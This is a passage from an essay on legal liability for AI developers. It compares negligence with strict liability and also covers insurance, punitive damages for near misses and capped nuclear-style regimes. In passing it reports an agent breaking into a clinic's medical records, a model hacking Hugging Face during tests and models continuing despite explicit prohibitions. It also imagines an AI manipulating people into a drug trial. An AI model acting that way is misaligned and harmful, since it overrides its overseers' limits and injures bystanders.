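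Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed an overdose of a drug. The appeals court held that if an act is careless because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a judge or jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. This reasoning would help a victim in the example, but she could not be sure that her judge would adopt it.

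The rules can also affect whether the developer releases the product. Suppose it expects to earn $15 million before paying for research or damages. Under negligence it releases the product. Under strict liability it would lose $3 million even after doing the research, so it cancels the release. Cancelling is a good result if the product does little for anyone else. But if other people would gain $10 million in benefits that the developer cannot charge for, the total benefit is $25 million and the total cost is $18 million, so cancelling would deprive society of a net $7 million.

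### Is advanced AI ultrahazardous?

American courts already impose strict liability for some "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, thinks advanced AI belongs among them. Models are getting better at breaking into computers, and their safeguards are bound to be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from studying the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done.

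The Restatement (Third) of Torts sets two main conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for instance, Oregon's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a gun manufacturer.

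| Condition | A developer's own hacking tests | An AI travel agent sold to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Serious risk remains after reasonable care | Disputed | Harder to show |
| The risk is of physical harm | Only if the agent might reach something like a hospital or power grid | Rarely, although Ruth Keller was in intensive care |
| The activity is uncommon | Yes | Doubtful once many businesses use such agents |
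| The defendant carried out the activity itself | Yes | No, the developer supplied the model |

The doctrine therefore fits hacking tests better than ordinary products, but it does not fit even tests well. The Hugging Face break-in may not be the "perfect example" Porcaro calls it, because OpenAI had received several warnings and carried on testing. A court could blame the break-in on carelessness, which would not show how much risk remains when a developer is careful. Anthropic's replays, in which a model often carried on despite an explicit prohibition, are better evidence of a risk that instructions alone cannot remove. But a developer could run many tests on machines with no outside connection, whereas an agent that books flights has to use the internet.

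The requirement of physical harm is a bigger problem. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage rather than financial loss and stolen data. He hopes courts will extend it, especially where a cyberattack could hurt people. If they don't, Hugging Face would be no better off than under negligence.

Ramakrishnan expects that as dangerous abilities spread to more companies' models, it will become harder to argue that developing such models is uncommon. Bystanders could then lose the protection of strict liability just as the danger to them became more widespread. This is another reason to drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, as Shavell recommends, although a trial judge bound by that requirement could not drop it.

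State legislatures are free to ignore all these conditions, and Porcaro suggests they act. His version might make the company hosting a model and the model's user jointly liable. In the travel-agent case, Ruth Keller could then collect her whole loss from the engineering firm, which had no practical way to test the model. Placing liability on the developer would follow Weil's reasoning more closely.

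### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Like Herbosch, Ramakrishnan worries that developers would pay for all the harm they cause but could not charge for all the good they do. He imagines a developer deciding how openly its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid an overdose, but a few may use the answer to hurt themselves. If the developer had to pay for every such case, it would save money by making the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

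Shavell and Weil would deal with this by subsidising activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work for general-purpose models. Even a generously subsidised developer would save money by refusing the question about doses, unless the government paid it to answer that kind of question. Legislatures are unlikely to write such detailed subsidies, and few officials would know how to set them.

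Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's account of negligence law. Courts can find that releasing a product was itself careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that nobody should play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan thinks jurors would have little sympathy for a developer that released a dangerous model and then said nobody could have predicted its behaviour.

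These cases are only a partial answer to Weil. The woman in *Bolton v. Stone* lost because the risk of hitting her had been very small. A jury would also seldom conclude that a developer should not have released a frontier model at all, because such a model is unlikely to be so harmful that no one should use it. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent. The developers said they had taken reasonable precautions, but that is the defence Weil wants to abolish.

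Ramakrishnan agrees that victims should not have to reconstruct a developer's mistakes in every case. He proposes a "malfunction doctrine" based on an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Under that rule, if a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless. Under the malfunction doctrine, if an AI agent did something comparable to a serious crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violated people's legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

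Making developers pay even when they were careful would help victims who cannot find an expert witness to show that a developer was careless. Many independent specialists in frontier AI used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on their cooperation to test new models.

Under the stronger version, Ruth Keller would get her case to a jury by showing that the agent had broken into the clinic's records. The developer could still defeat her claim by proving that it had trained and tested the model carefully, a defense that Weil's rule does not allow. The two proposals therefore differ in practice only when a developer can prove it was careful.

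Ramakrishnan even says he is open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions, since these are usually strong evidence of negligence. Many of his objections to strict liability concern other situations, such as a user who misuses good information or a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. A rule covering only what agents do to strangers on their own initiative, like the one in Rhode Island's bills, would avoid most of these objections. Such a rule might make agents too cautious about logging in to websites, but that seems a modest drawback compared with the benefit of keeping them out of strangers' medical records.

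### Open models, cost and the incentive to be careful

Industry groups have raised similar objections in testimony on state bills. TechNet, for example, warned about the effect on people who release models openly, who often earn nothing from the uses they could have to pay for. Ramakrishnan points out that an open model good at finding security flaws might help defenders more than attackers, and strict liability would not account for the defenders' gains.

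Strict liability could also have the opposite effect and encourage risky open releases. A criminal who runs a downloaded copy leaves no logs with the developer, so his victims may never be able to prove which model he used. A developer could therefore avoid paying by releasing its model openly. Under negligence, as Ramakrishnan notes, the developer would also have to consider that a court might call that choice careless.

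The objection about cost is an old one. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case, sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. The judge rejected the objection, writing that if an owner's earnings from a machine would not pay for the damage, it was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Ramakrishnan answers with the example of vaccines, which protect many people besides those who buy them. Liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. According to Weil, who criticises his views, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier fears that state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming. That last concern does not fit strict liability well, because only negligence requires a court to know what a careful developer would have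 done.

Strict liability does not make a company that can pay its debts less careful, although some industry witnesses argue that it would because care would no longer be a defence. In the earlier example, further research lowers the developer's costs from $20 million to $18 million under strict liability, but raises them from zero to $8 million under negligence. Negligence gives a developer a strong reason to reach the legal standard, because falling just short can make it liable for everything. But once it has met the standard, further care does not reduce what it owes.

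The witnesses' claim can be right, however, when the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

### Harm too large for the company to pay

A company cannot lose more than it has, so if its assets are worth $5 billion, damages of $200 billion are no worse for its shareholders than damages of $5 billion. Ramakrishnan uses these figures in an example where a developer chooses between three safety programmes. The table shows what each would cost the developer on average.

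| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of a $200 billion catastrophe | Developer's expected loss if liable | Total cost if liable | Total cost if a court accepts the programme as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

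Under strict liability the developer is liable whatever it does, so it chooses the basic programme at $60 million. Now suppose that it would be judged under negligence and that courts would accept only the advanced programme. The advanced programme then costs $50 million and the basic one still costs $60 million, so the developer chooses the advanced one. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can work better here. It also lets a company's lawyers argue to managers that following best practice may save the company from ruin.

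But his figures also show a problem with negligence. Moving from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so a court applying the Hand formula should require the comprehensive programme. A developer that expected this would choose the basic programme, at $60 million, over full compliance, at $200 million. Negligence improves on strict liability in this example only if courts require less care than they should.

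Ramakrishnan also warns that after a disaster, while the victims' lawsuits are still in progress, a developer facing ruin may rush out an even riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose. One of his suggestions is to make directors and officers personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having hired independent experts to look for the danger. They could not pay $200 billion either, but their own money would be at stake.

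### Could insurance fill the gap?

Lawmakers could raise the amount at stake by requiring developers to buy insurance. Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's example must have $35 billion of cover, and its insurer bases the premium on the actual risk. The cover and the developer's own assets would together put $40 billion at stake. Under strict liability, the three programmes would cost the developer $410 million, $250 million and $240 million on average, including the premium, so it would choose the comprehensive one, which costs the least.

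Insurance would be hard to find. The $35 billion is more than twice the roughly $16 billion available for a nuclear accident in the United States, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. If every developer paid the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive to be careful. Regulators would also have to estimate how much harm a system could do before deciding how much cover to require.

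Insurance is more promising for smaller losses like Ruth Keller's. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some kinds of harm. It predicts that the market for insuring AI agents will grow, while safer self-driving cars may reduce demand for motor insurance.

But compulsory insurance cannot replace liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticise the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If a careful developer owes Ruth Keller nothing, its insurer owes her nothing either, and has no reason to charge less to insure a safer model.

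### Punitive damages for near misses

Some harms are too large for any court to compensate. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil calls these harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, a disaster that stops the courts from working, and the death of a million people, which no company or insurer could pay for.

Nobody can collect damages after such a catastrophe, so Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate them and also pay punitive damages for deploying a system that might have done something far worse.

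The size of the award would depend on how often such near misses happen. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, and *N* near misses occur for each catastrophe, each near miss should cost the developer

*L* ÷ *N*.

If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the award would be $10 billion. A large developer or its insurers might be able to pay that. With only ten near misses, the award would be $1 trillion, which would bankrupt the developer. Weil accepts that his method fails if near misses are rare. They might be, because a capable system with bad goals could behave well until it had a chance to do much more harm.

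Current law allows nothing close to these sums. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award to a couple whose compensation was $1 million, and said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. If Ruth Keller's loss was $10 million, that guideline would allow punitive damages of less than $100 million, or under 1% of the $10 billion in the example.

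There is some precedent for going further. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But a jury can estimate the likely profits of a business fraud far more easily than the chance that a misbehaving agent would have caused a catastrophe.

Huge penalties for near misses would also give developers a reason to hide them. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins by searching its records, and it might have searched less eagerly if each discovery could have cost it $10 billion. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers who injure someone and have failed to look for the incident or disclose it. If legislators adopted Weil's proposal, they would also need a rule like this.

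### Strict, capped and placed on one party

Nuclear law offers a compromise. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of western Europe, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was careful. Victims generally cannot sue the reactor's manufacturer or other suppliers. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and countries have usually capped its liability. Under the American Price-Anderson Act, suppliers can still be liable, but their liability is covered up to a limit. Beyond that limit, Congress decides what further help to provide.

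A similar law for AI would greatly help someone like Ruth Keller. She would have one defendant with the money to pay her, and would not need to prove who had been careless or which company had contributed most to her injury.

Legislators would first have to choose which one company would be liable. Copying the nuclear rule directly would make the travel-software company liable, because it operates the agent, and protect the model's developer from liability. That works for nuclear power because there are few operators and each needs a licence. AI has thousands of deployers, many of them small, so the developer is the better choice. But the software company would then have less reason to restrict what its agent could open. To counter this, the developer could write safety conditions into its contracts and charge careless customers more.

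The cap is harder to justify. In Ramakrishnan's example, with $16 billion at stake and fully insured, the basic safety programme would cost the developer $170 million, the advanced one $130 million and the comprehensive one $216 million. The developer would choose the advanced programme, which is better than the basic one but leaves the public exposed to $800 million of expected harm that the comprehensive programme would prevent. Weil rejects a cap for this reason. He thinks it makes sense only if liability is meant mainly to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters.

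Nuclear regulators partly make up for the weak incentive with detailed safety rules. Weil doubts that anyone could write equivalent rules for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation has examined other arrangements, including a no-fault compensation scheme and immunity for developers that pass audits, and wants more research on combining them. A no-fault fund could pay Ruth Keller quickly, but it would do little to prevent future accidents unless developers with worse records had to pay more into it.

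Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits cannot be the main protection against the largest risks, whichever rule courts adopt. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce these risks, and independent experts or officials to check their work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in a newspaper article that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging.
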